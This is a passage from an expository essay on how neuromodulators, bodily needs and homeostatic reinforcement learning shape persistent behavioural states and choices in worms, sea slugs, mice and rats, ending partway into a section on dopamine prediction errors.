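Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013), in *Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*, identified the cells that send and receive the serotonin that keeps a worm dwelling and the PDF that keeps it roaming. They began with 57 mutant strains, each lacking one component that neurons use to communicate. They left single worms on a lawn for 16 hours, then counted how many squares of an 86-square grid each worm's tracks had entered. Normal worms explored about 70 per cent of the lawn. A few strains explored more, but two of these had trouble feeding, and underfed worms roam anyway. One strain that explored more despite feeding normally lacked MOD-1, a serotonin receptor. Worms that couldn't make serotonin also explored more than normal.

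In films of normal worms, the chance that a bout of dwelling lasted longer than *t* seconds was close to e^(−*t*/482), so about 29 per cent of bouts lasted more than ten minutes and 8 per cent more than twenty. Under this formula, a worm that has dwelt for ten minutes is as likely to stay another ten as one that has just started dwelling. That counts against the worm leaving after a set time or a set amount of food. Worms without serotonin had shorter bouts of dwelling and longer bouts of roaming, so serotonin prolongs dwelling and shortens roaming.

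Ben Arous, Laffont and Chatenay (2009), in *Molecular and Sensory Basis of a Food Related Two-State Behavior*, had also linked the two states to serotonin, but found that worms unable to make serotonin dwelt more, not less. Flavell and colleagues think a second mutation in the strain used at the time probably explains the difference.

The serotonin comes from two types of neuron. NSM sits in the worm's throat, and HSN, in the middle of the body, also controls egg-laying. Worms explored too much if either type lacked serotonin. The serotonin appears to act on three other types of neuron, AIY, RIF and ASI, which promote exploration. These neurons have a channel called MOD-1 that lets in chloride when serotonin binds to it, and the chloride inhibits them. PDF works through a different kind of receptor, which raises the level of the messenger molecule cAMP inside the cell. When the researchers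 used light to produce cAMP in the cells with PDF receptors, the worms went into long bouts of roaming.

This explains how each chemical promotes its own state, but not why a worm is almost never in both at once. Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021), in *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, recorded ten neurons at once in freely crawling worms. NSM became active an average of 23 seconds before dwelling began and typically stayed active for minutes. Meanwhile, activity fell in the neurons that drive movement, including AVB, which releases PDF.

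They then recorded from mutants and found the following:

| Worm | NSM, which releases serotonin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Active for minutes, while AVB is quiet | Roams or dwells |
| No serotonin | Active in much shorter bouts | Dwells less |
| No PDF receptor | Active for longer, often together with AVB | Often moves at speeds between roaming and dwelling |
| Neither | Active for longer, often together with AVB | Spends over a third of its time at in-between speeds |

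Surprisingly, the result for worms without serotonin means that NSM needs its own serotonin to stay active. Ji and colleagues explain this by mutual inhibition. The cells with MOD-1 receptors suppress NSM, apparently through the cells with PDF receptors, and NSM's serotonin suppresses the cells with MOD-1. Whichever side is more active therefore reduces the inhibition it receives, so the state lasts. When the researchers switched on the MOD-1 cells with light, NSM's activity fell and stayed low until the light went off.

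Without PDF signalling, NSM is no longer inhibited, so NSM and the movement neurons are active together and the worm moves at a speed that suits neither state. A normal worm needs these chemical signals to do one thing at a time.

The circuit also responds to food. A neuron called AIA receives signals about food odours and acts on both sides of the circuit, while NSM has an ending in the gut that detects swallowed bacteria. Ji and colleagues suggest that smelling food while swallowing it favours dwelling, and that the smell alone favours roaming. Worms with AIA silenced roamed less than normal worms when a richer patch of food was close enough to smell, and dwelt less on a uniform lawn of bacteria.

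A state should also bias several behaviours together. Scheer and Bargmann (2023), in *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, filmed 1,586 worms on small lawns, which they left about once every 95 minutes. About 80 per cent of these departures came during roaming, although a typical worm roamed only 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers used light to stop worms from feeding, roaming began at once but departures built up over the next ten minutes. So roaming makes a departure more likely without triggering it. Cermak and colleagues found that worms also lay more eggs when they roam, and that dopamine helps link egg-laying to movement. But a state doesn't change every behaviour, since the worms fed at the same rate in both states.

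### When hunger overrides avoidance

Hunger can reverse how the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* responds to the smell of prey. A hungry slug turns towards the smell and bites, while a full one turns away. A very hungry slug may also bite at something mildly noxious.

In 2012 Keiko Hirayama and Rhanor Gillette traced this reversal to the network of neurons that controls feeding. They removed the nervous systems of slugs whose appetite they had already tested, and recorded the commands that would have turned the body. When they briefly stimulated a sensory nerve, nervous systems from slugs with a strong appetite produced commands to turn towards the stimulus, and those from slugs with a weak appetite produced commands to turn away. Artificially exciting the feeding network switched the command from away to towards. The network's level of excitation sets the direction of the turn, so the slug can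 make this choice without separately comparing the value of eating with the risk of harm.

Serotonin raises that excitation. In 2008 Nathan Hatcher, Gillette and colleagues measured serotonin in single neurons of the feeding network and found that, a day after a large meal, the cells held about a quarter as much as those of unfed slugs. This correlation doesn't prove that the fall in serotonin makes a full slug turn away. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of serotonin as a signal of plenty, because NSM in the worm releases serotonin during feeding, whereas the slug's serotonin is highest in hunger.

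Neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that release the small protein AgRP become active when the mouse lacks food. Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues reported in 2018 that hunger reduced mice's responses to inflammatory pain, the lasting kind that follows an injury, but not to sudden pain. Activating the AgRP neurons in fed mice had the same effect. Activating only the AgRP neurons that send fibres to the parabrachial nucleus, a hindbrain region that relays pain signals, also had this effect and worked about as well as painkillers. A hungry mouse can therefore search for food despite a sore paw and still pull the paw away from something hot.

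Fear gives way to hunger less consistently. In 2016 Joseph Burnett, Michael Krashes and colleagues found that hunger in mice could suppress thirst, anxious behaviour, inborn fear and interest in other mice, but often only when food was available. This fits the value model fairly well, since taking a risk makes sense only if there is something to gain. The pain results are harder to explain as weighing costs and benefits, because hunger reduced the response to pain itself and the mice could not earn food by bearing it.

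### A mouse between food and water

Pain and hunger require different actions, and one may block the other. Hunger and thirst are more evenly matched. The old puzzle known as Buridan's donkey is what an animal would do if it were equally hungry and thirsty and stood midway between food and water. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested this in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*.

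The researchers restricted the mice's food and water, held each mouse's head still, and placed two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water and the other a salted liquid food. On two thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the spout the mouse licked first gave it a drop of about 5 microlitres. On the remaining trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. Trials came a few seconds apart, and the mice did hundreds before they wanted no more of either.

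The mice chose in long runs, taking food many times in a row before switching abruptly to water, and later switching back. When hunger and thirst were roughly in balance, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Run lengths fitted a constant 6.1 per cent chance that a run would end after each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. At that rate, 27 per cent of runs end within five choices and 15 per cent go past thirty.

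Needs still mattered. Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at any moment by how many more drops of water it went on to take before it stopped, and its hunger in the same way. After scaling both by the usual totals for a session, they calculated

relative need = (thirst − hunger) / (thirst + hunger)

which runs from −1 for a mouse that is only hungry to +1 for one that is only thirsty. A mouse with thirst 0.6 and hunger 0.4 scores 0.2. Each rise of 0.1 on this scale made the mouse about 4 percentage points more likely to choose water. But its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did. The measure has a weakness, which is that it infers thirst from later drinking, so a score of zero means that the mouse would go on to take equal shares of food and water, not that its body lacked them equally.

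While the mice chose, the researchers recorded from hundreds of neurons at a time across the cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and midbrain. They looked at the last second before each odour, when the mouse couldn't know when the next trial would start or whether it would offer a reward. About 20 per cent of the neurons fired at rates that varied with the mouse's next choice. The hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of this information than the cortex, although one layer of the orbitofrontal cortex carried some. A computer program using all the recorded neurons predicted the next choice with high accuracy.

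The neurons' activity did not just reflect the taste of the last reward, because the program did about as well after unrewarded trials. Its predictions also got worse just before a switch, which wouldn't happen if the activity only reflected the past. A mouse in this task has usually settled on food or water before it can choose.

### The landscape model

Richman and colleagues explain the runs with a model borrowed from the physics of molecules. The brain's activity is a point moving over a landscape with three wells, one for food, one for water and one for everything else. The height of the landscape at position *x* is, in essence,

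*U*(*x*) = −log[*sT*φ_water(*x*) + *sH*φ_food(*x*) + φ_other(*x*)]

Here *T* is thirst, *H* is hunger, and *s* sets how much they count against other needs. Each φ is a bell-shaped curve centred on one well. A thirstier mouse has a deeper water well. Over a short time d*t*, the point moves by

−*g*∇*U* d*t* + *n*√d*t* × a random number

The first term pulls the point downhill with strength *g*, and the second pushes it in a random direction with strength *n*. When the odour arrives, the mouse chooses water if the point is in the zone around the water well and food if it is in the zone around the food well.

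When the point is in the water zone, each drink makes that zone's well a little shallower, but the mouse keeps choosing water until random noise pushes the point over the ridge. The mouse's needs make some switches easier than others, but the timing of each switch is random. The mouse would switch constantly if there were too much noise, and would keep choosing one reward long after it had had enough if there were too little.

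The researchers fitted *g*, *n* and *s* to the mice's choices, then used the fitted model to predict features of the data they had not fitted. The model predicted that brain activity would stay near one well for many trials and then cross quickly to another, and the recordings showed this pattern. It also predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait, even with no change in its needs, because the point has more time to wander. Mice did switch more after longer waits.

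Richman and colleagues tested whether thirst moves this activity by using light to stimulate neurons in the subfornical organ that respond when the blood becomes too concentrated. In mice that were hungry but not thirsty, ten seconds of stimulation sometimes caused a switch from food to water and sometimes did nothing. Mice that switched kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. The researchers then repeated the stimulation with the spouts out of reach and no odours, so that the mice had nothing to choose. On average, brain activity moved towards the pattern that normally came before water choices, then slowly drifted back. Sometimes it moved a long way and stayed there, and sometimes it barely changed.

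These stimulation results come from only two mice in each version. The researchers had to multiply the model's downhill pull by 3.3 to match the results closely, though they report that the model behaved similarly without the change. They found no region that controlled the switches, but they sampled only a small part of the brain and could have missed one.

Nobody measured a neuromodulator in this experiment, which is the bigger gap for the neuromodulator model. Richman and colleagues suggest that widespread neuromodulator release could reshape the landscape, but they also suggest changes in synaptic strength or other network activity. The experiment is good evidence that a persistent state guides choice in mice, but the worm still provides better evidence that neuromodulators maintain such a state.

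### What a chooser that takes the higher value would do

A mouse that always took the option with the higher value would behave differently. If its thirst started at 100 and its hunger at 80, and each drop of water or food lowered the matching need by one, it would drink 20 times, until the two needs were equal, and then alternate between food and water. If each drop took a couple of minutes to register, the mouse would overshoot and settle into runs of eating and drinking, but it would switch between them at regular intervals.

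Adding noise to each choice doesn't make a mouse persist. When its needs are balanced, a mouse with noisy choices would repeat its last choice half the time, so its chance of ten repeats in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The chance is about 35 per cent for a mouse that repeats its last choice 90 per cent of the time.

A penalty for switching pursuits does not easily explain why mice choose food or water in runs. Consider a mouse whose hunger and thirst both start at 100 and fall by 1 with each reward. If it switched only when the other need was more than 10 units greater, it would drink 11 times, eat 22 times, drink 22 times, and continue in runs of 22. Real runs varied far more than this, and how much a mouse ate in one run did not predict how much it drank in the next. It is also unclear what the penalty would be when both spouts are equally close. Mice free to move around a chamber chose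 in similar runs, even though they had to go back across the chamber to get the same reward again.

A better version of the value model allows the values to drift. If the worth of water and the worth of food to the mouse each drifted at random over tens of seconds, a mouse that took the higher of the two would also choose in irregular runs and switch abruptly. The recordings don't rule this out, because Richman and colleagues measured activity along a single line, from the pattern before food choices to the pattern before water choices, and a difference between two drifting values would also move along that line. The experiment does rule out the possibility that the mouse recalculates the values of food and water from its needs each time it chooses.

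### Redescribing the mouse as maximising utility

An economist could object that all these animals maximise a utility that depends on their condition, so that water is worth more to a thirsty mouse. Such a utility function is valid and works well for long-run averages. The landscape model can supply one. If needs stay constant for long enough, the model's point spends most of its time where the landscape is low, and the probability of finding it at a given place falls exponentially with the height there. Economists and computer scientists often use the same formula for agents that maximise utility with some random error, so the depth of each well can serve as its utility.

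The description also helps us work out why the states change when they do. Ben Arous and colleagues found that the balance between roaming and dwelling depends on the concentration of food. The review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* reports that worms were more likely to reject mediocre food if they had previously eaten something better. A biologist who assumes that a worm stays when the present patch is worth more than searching could predict both results without knowing anything about the worm's neurons.

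The order of the choices is hard to explain with a utility function alone. To make a maximiser repeat its last choice 90 per cent of the time when food and water are equally good, we can add a bonus of 2.2 to the utility of that choice. The usual formula for noisy choice then gives a probability of repeating of 1/(1 + e^(−2.2)), or 0.9. But mice switch more after a long wait, so the bonus has to fade with time. It also has to appear without any previous choice, because stimulating the thirst neurons in a sated mouse can start a run of drinking. With these additions, the utility function fits the choices, but only because the bonus matches the persistent state at each step, so the state is what explains their order.

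A utility function that can depend on anything about the moment will fit any behaviour. For example, worms without the PDF receptor often move at an intermediate speed, and we could say that this speed has the highest utility for them. That would only restate the behaviour, which is explained by the loss of inhibition in the circuit. A utility explanation becomes testable only when we measure the animal's condition separately from its choices, for example from the concentration of its blood. Richman and colleagues did not measure it separately.

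Suppose a mouse in a run of food choices is offered one drop of food or three of water. If the bonus for repeating is a real value that the mouse adds to the value of the food, the mouse should switch once the extra water is worth more than the bonus. The switching point should be steady enough to measure, much like the ratio at which a monkey will trade one juice for another. If the mouse's choice depends mainly on its state when the odour arrives, extra water should have less effect. Richman and colleagues always offered the same amounts, so their data can't distinguish these possibilities.

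The worm's circuit also resembles a value comparison, but its input from AIA doesn't consistently favour one option, as a value should. The circuit contains two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. Such groups tend to settle in favour of the one with the stronger input, and many models of value-based choice work this way. When Ji and colleagues stimulated AIA with weak light, however, roaming worms mostly started to dwell, while stronger light made dwelling worms roam. AIA behaves more like a source of information whose effect depends on the rest of the circuit than like an input that favours either state.

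### Whether these signals are really diffuse

The word "diffuse" is also open to objection, because many of these signals act on particular cells. Mutant worms that lack MOD-1 explore too much, and Flavell and colleagues corrected this by restoring it in the RIF neurons alone. AgRP neurons are also selective, since those that reach the parabrachial nucleus can suppress pain by themselves.

The objection is right about the anatomy. A neuromodulator's effect depends on how quickly cells remove it as well as on which cells have receptors for it. Worms lacking the transporter that takes serotonin back into cells explored less than normal worms, presumably because the serotonin stayed outside the cells for longer. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, a review of methods for studying the worm's circuits, likewise attributes a neuromodulator's effect to where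 it is released and its local concentration.

The neuromodulator model requires a signal that lasts and that changes several behaviours together, but the signal does not have to reach every cell. Flavell and colleagues found that the cells that release and detect serotonin and PDF form a circuit that does not follow the worm's map of synapses. A researcher with the complete map would still have to find the receptors to know which cells hold the worm in a state.

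The objection does rule out treating "serotonin" as the name of a state. Researchers still disagree, for example, about what serotonin from the neuron ADF does. *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions*, a recent review, reports that it promotes roaming through a receptor called SER-5, the opposite of what serotonin from NSM does. Flavell and colleagues found no change in exploration when they removed either ADF's serotonin or SER-5. They measured worms on plentiful food, so ADF may matter only in other conditions, such as when worms are so full that they stop moving.

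## How bodily needs are turned into reward

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to get reward, but it takes the reward as given. In a video game, the programmer passes the score to the agent as a number. A mouse at a puddle gets only sensations such as cold and wetness, which its brain has to turn into reward. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) calls this the reward paradox. It means the theory risks becoming circular, explaining what animals seek by reward while defining reward as whatever they seek.

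How rewarding something is depends on what the body lacks. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives the examples of warmth, which is more pleasant when we are cold, and seawater, which tastes good to someone short of sodium. If reward measures how far an outcome meets a bodily need, a biologist can work out the reward from the state of the body without first watching what the animal seeks.

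### Reward as a fall in drive

The psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that rewards work by reducing drives. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a formula and joined it to reinforcement learning. They treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each variable the body regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature. The setpoints together make another point in this space, and the drive *D* measures the distance between the two:

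*D* = (Σ |setpointᵢ − levelᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

reward = *D* before − *D* after

Suppose a mouse is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water. If *n* and *m* are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(4² + 3²) = 5. Eating 4 units of food leaves only the water deficit, so the drive falls to 3 and the mouse gets a reward of 2. Drinking 3 units of water then reduces the drive to 0, for a reward of 3. If the mouse drinks first, it gets 1 for the water and then 4 for the food, so the total reward is 5 in either order.

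The totals match because each reward is a difference between two drives, so the drives in between cancel out. The same cancelling makes a dangerous route look just as good. The mouse could go without food and water until its deficits reached 12 and 9, which would raise the drive to 15 and cost it 10, and then earn 15 by filling both. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, separates the routes. Here a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much:

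| Route | Drive at each step | Rewards | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, then water | 5, 3, 0 | 2, 3 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Water, then food | 5, 4, 0 | 1, 4 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Go without, then fill both | 5, 15, 0 | −10, 15 | 5 | 3.5 |

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the pattern is general. For any route that ends at the setpoint,

total discounted reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

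where *D*₀ is the starting drive and *γ* is the discount factor, 0.9 in the table. The mouse can't change *D*₀, so the route that earns the most reward is also the one that keeps the discounted sum of its drives lowest. They conclude that animals need to discount the future in order to stay healthy. That conclusion depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that paid a penalty equal to its drive at every step would avoid the third route without any discounting.

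The model also explains why animals stop eating. If the mouse swallowed 8 units of food at once, it would go from 4 units short to 4 units over. The drive would still be 5, so the meal would produce no reward. A mouse eating one unit at a time would stop after the fourth, because the fifth would raise the drive from 3 to about 3.2.

Simpler models calculate reward by multiplying the amount of food by the animal's hunger, so at a given level of hunger, 8 units are always worth twice as much as 4. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, show that this product is an approximation. They define the desirability of a bodily state as minus half the squared deficit. If an animal is *m* units short and gains *r* units, desirability rises by *mr* − *r*²/2, which is close to *mr* when *r* is small compared with *m*. With *m* = 4 and *r* = 8, the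 reward is zero because the animal ends up 4 units over instead of 4 units short.

Straight-line distance awkwardly gives an animal with only one need the same reward of 1 for each unit of food, whether it is starving or slightly hungry. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require *n* to be larger than *m*, and *m* to be larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a mouse that needs only food has a drive equal to its squared deficit. One unit of food then gives a reward of 7 when the mouse is 4 units short, but only 3 when it is 2 units short. Thirst makes food less rewarding. If the mouse is 4 units short of both food and water, the first unit of food gives a reward of about 4.3 instead of 7. This agrees with evidence that animals' needs compete, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

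With these exponents the mouse also avoids risk. When it is 4 units short of food, a certain 2 units earns a reward of 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing earns 8 on average. Real animals sometimes take the risk. Juechems and Summerfield cite birds that forage more riskily at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night, and count this as evidence for setpoints. But a bird that will die without 4 more units should gamble, because 2 units won't save it, and this version of the drive would make it choose the certain 2. A minimum that the bird must meet, like the lethal limits Hamidi and Deacon describe, explains the birds' behaviour better.

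Hull's theory could not explain why animals prepare for needs they don't yet have, but the model does better. Alcohol lowers body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received an injection of alcohol each day after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the drop in their temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. Warming up early moves it away from its setpoint for a while, but it loses less reward this way than it would from the chill.

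### The salt experiment

If reward depends on present need, an animal should be able to value something differently without trying it again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so the experimenters could create a need for it that the rats had never experienced.

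In one experiment, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into a rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

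After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, although they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the shortage had not simply made them more active or keener on levers in general. When the experimenters later let them taste the salt, they mostly made the licking movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

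A learner that stores only how good each cue has been can't do this. Suppose the rat's stored value for the salt lever is −3, and the salt is now worth +5 to it. If the rat corrects its estimate by a fifth of each error, the first taste raises the value to −1.4, the second to about −0.1 and the third to +0.9, so it would have to taste the salt three times before the lever attracted it. Keeping a separate value for each state of the body wouldn't help, because the rat had never been short of sodium and so had nothing stored for that state. Multiplying the stored value by the strength of the need wouldn't help either, because −3 times any positive number is still negative.

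The rat can succeed if it stores what the lever predicts instead of how good the outcome was. For example, it might learn that the lever means 4 units of sodium. When its sodium is at the setpoint, 4 more units would raise the drive from 0 to 4, a reward of −4. When it is 5 units short, the same 4 units would lower the drive from 5 to 1, a reward of +4. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the reward differs because the rat's sodium level has changed.

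This also rules out the simplest version of the homeostatic model, in which the agent calculates reward from need but stores a value for each action and updates it by trial and error. That agent would still have to taste the salt before it could update the stored value. The salt experiment supports a second version described by Keramati and Gutkin, in which the agent learns what each action leads to and estimates how much that outcome would reduce its present drive.

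The neuromodulator model can also explain the result. Sodium shortage might put the rat into a state in which anything it associates with salt becomes attractive, without the rat calculating how much salt it needs. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving slightly depleted rats one lever that delivers a little salt and another that delivers far too much. If rats calculate their need, they should prefer the first lever, whereas a general salt-seeking state would give them no reason to prefer it.

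Recordings of dopamine don't settle the matter. Van Swieten and Bogacz discuss an experiment by Jackson Cone and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue predicted salt while their sodium levels were normal, then encountered the cue again when they were sodium-depleted. Dopamine rose in response to the salt but not to the cue. In van Swieten and Bogacz's model, need scales the prediction error, so an animal that doesn't need salt learns little about a cue for it. Robinson and Berridge's rats had clearly learned what their lever predicted, so a brain may store what a cue predicts even when it has learned little from dopamine about the cue's value. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* also reports that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's need, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives much of this dopamine,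 did not change salt appetite.

### Taste as a forecast

A drink takes time to reach the blood. If reward came only after the drive fell, the animal would have done many other things by then and couldn't tell which one had led to the reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much the food or drink will reduce the drive, and bases the reward on this estimate.

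A 1969 experiment by David McFarland supports them. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Only the group that received water in the mouth started using the yellow key. But when McFarland varied how much water went by each route, the animals stopped once they had received a certain total, regardless of route. Water seems to act as a reward when it enters the mouth and to end thirst once it is in the body.

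If taste provides the reward, an animal should find a substance rewarding when it tastes right, even if it doesn't meet the animal's need. Lithium tastes like sodium to a rat but does nothing to restore its sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) notes that sodium-depleted rats like lithium salt as much as sodium salt, and prefer both to potassium salt. Simulated rats that started with the same estimate for lithium and sodium showed the same preferences. The researchers had tuned the simulation to match real rats' low preference for potassium, so that part of the match was expected. But they had not tuned it to the dopamine recordings, and its prediction errors still rose with sodium shortage and fell as the rats became sated, much as dopamine does.

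Very tasty food is more of a problem for the model, because people and animals keep eating it after they have met their needs. To reproduce this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus *T* to the reward that doesn't depend on need. For example, if the drive is the squared deficit, each bite supplies 1 unit, and *T* is 4, the agent eats until it is 2 units over its setpoint. The bonus gives sensible results, but adding it means accepting that part of the reward from food doesn't come from the drive.

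### "Liking" as a loan

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives pleasant tastes a different role. He starts from Kent Berridge's distinction between "liking", the pleasure a taste gives, and "wanting", the pull that food has on behaviour. For Dayan, "liking" is an early guess at what a food is worth, which the brain takes back when the gut reports the food's real worth. He borrows the mathematics from a method for speeding up learning in machines, called potential-based shaping. It adds one term to the prediction error:

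error = reward now + (guess now − guess before) + value of the new state − value of the old state

Suppose a mouse eats a sweet berry. As soon as the mouse tastes it, the guess about the nourishment to come rises from 0 to 1, producing an error of +1 while the mouse still knows what it did to get the berry. Later, the gut signals nourishment worth 1 and the guess drops back to 0. These two changes cancel, so the mouse has nothing more to learn. If the berry had contained only artificial sweetener, the gut would have signaled no nourishment, and the −1 from the falling guess would have cancelled the earlier +1. A bad guess can therefore mislead the mouse for a while, but it can't change what the mouse eventually learns.

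Dayan simulated an animal learning about three flavours. The first was moderately sweet and just as nutritious as it tasted, and the animal learned its value quickly. The second was nutritious but not sweet, and its value rose slowly but ended up the highest. The third was very sweet with no nutrition, and it became attractive almost at once and then lost all its value. Dayan knew of no experiment that had compared three such flavours.

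Experiments that separate the taste of food from its effects in the gut give him some support. They suggest that these effects influence how much animals go on to eat more than taste does. When animals learn how nourishing a new food is, their "liking" for its taste changes only a little, while their "wanting" changes a lot. This fits the idea that the brain makes a fairly fixed guess from taste and later overrides it with experience. The main difficulty is timing, because the brain has to hold each guess, and remember which food it was about, until signals arrive from the gut. Animals given nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart often credit the wrong one.

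Dayan also suggests that the gut's signal might itself be an estimate. Evolution may have given animals a function that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body, with every rise in the estimate acting as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin's reward already has this form. If the estimate is minus the drive, a fall in drive from 5 to 3 raises the estimate from −5 to −3. In both accounts, the intermediate estimates cancel when the rewards are added up, so errors in them don't affect the total. This is also why food first and water first earned the same total.

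### Setpoints for careers and money

Juechems and Summerfield extend setpoints from the body to goals that people learn, such as becoming financially secure or qualifying as a lawyer. They suggest that a student picks a goal like qualifying as a lawyer and then works towards it, from passing her exams to getting into law school. Each step is rewarding because it reduces her distance from the goal. She therefore doesn't have to compare the enormous number of possible futures she would face if she tried to maximise reward directly.

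People may sometimes work toward a set amount of money, even though few seem to reach a point where they want no more of it. In one study that Juechems and Summerfield cite, New York taxi drivers tended to work until they had earned a fixed amount and then go home, even when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted the most money for his time would work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones.

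They also tested the idea with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. The reward depended on whichever animal the player had fewer of. For example, a player with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2, and had to choose between offers such as one more lion or three more elephants. Players gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, varied with how much a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in another part varied with the imbalance itself.

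This evidence is weaker than it looks because people were paid for balance. Adding a lion would raise the payment from 2 to 3, while adding three elephants would leave it at 2, so anyone trying to earn money would also choose the lion. Juechems and Summerfield accept that turning the animals into money limits what the study can show. A better test would be to pay people the same for every animal and see whether they still kept the numbers even.

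A brain-scanning study of gambling comes closer to supporting the theory. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex followed how much people had won so far in each round, although their past winnings had no bearing on which gamble to take next and nobody had asked them to keep count. So at least one brain region tracks accumulated wealth, as the theory requires. The study doesn't show that people were comparing their winnings with a target.

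### Where setpoints come from

Evolution plausibly explains the setpoints for sodium and temperature, because animals whose bodies defended the wrong level left fewer descendants. But a stable level doesn't prove that the body contains a target. Body weight, for example, might stay steady because eating and energy use happen to balance there, much as the water in a leaking bucket settles at the height where the inflow equals the leak. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can still have a drive function, with its lowest point at the level where the system settles. Because the mathematics works with or without a target, a good fit can't show whether any neuron represents the setpoint.

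Evolution can't have supplied a setpoint for being a lawyer. Ordinary reinforcement learning says that people choose goals for the reward they expect, but this is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people derive some goals from simpler needs and pick up others from friends or advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people set goals. Their extension explains what keeps the student working once she has chosen law, but not the harder problem of why she chose it over medicine.

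Curiosity has no obvious setpoint either, since it is hard to say how much novelty is enough for an animal. Keramati and Gutkin list novelty and social rewards as a challenge for their theory. Dayan's approach can handle curiosity more easily because a guess about long-run worth doesn't need a target. He and Aenne Brielmann have proposed that a picture is pleasing when it better prepares the viewer's sensory system for what the viewer is likely to see next. The reward then comes from the improvement and can continue as long as there is something to learn.

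The homeostatic model is compatible with the value model, because the negative of the drive is a utility function. It gives every state of the body a number, with higher numbers for better states. A mouse that chose between gambles by their average effect on its drive would satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Juechems and Summerfield present separate needs as an alternative to a common currency, with the greatest need deciding what the animal does, but their formula also combines the needs into one distance before calculating reward. Raising the exponents makes the largest deficit count for more, but the result is still a single number that the animal can use to compare food with water. The homeostatic model therefore explains where the numbers in the value model might come from, including why water was worth 8 to the thirsty mouse at dusk.

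Like the value model, it also has difficulty explaining persistence. A mouse that always chose whichever option reduced its drive more would alternate between food and water once its needs were equal, but Richman and colleagues' mice chose the same one in long runs. Bodily need may well determine how rewarding food and water are, but something else must keep the mouse at one spout.

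## What dopamine and the other broadcast signals teach

Thirst can make water rewarding, but a mouse still has to learn which smells and paths lead to it. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries the reward prediction error that drives this learning. Recent experiments suggest that dopamine also drives learning that has little to do with reward. Other neuromodulators seem to affect how an animal learns and waits more than what it seeks.

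### The error behind a drop of juice

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the standard form of this error in the 1980s. They called it the temporal-difference error because it compares predictions made at successive moments:

δ = *r* + *γV*(next state) − *V*(present state)

This is the error the mouse got on its way to the puddle. *r* is the current reward, *V* is the value of a state, and *γ* is the discount factor applied to the value of the next state.

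Suppose a monkey sees a light come on, waits, and then gets juice worth 10. The monkey passes through two states, the light and the wait. Let *γ* be 0.9, and let the monkey correct each state's value by half the error it gets on leaving that state. The value of the time before the light stays at 0, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the wait begins | Error when the juice arrives |
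|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

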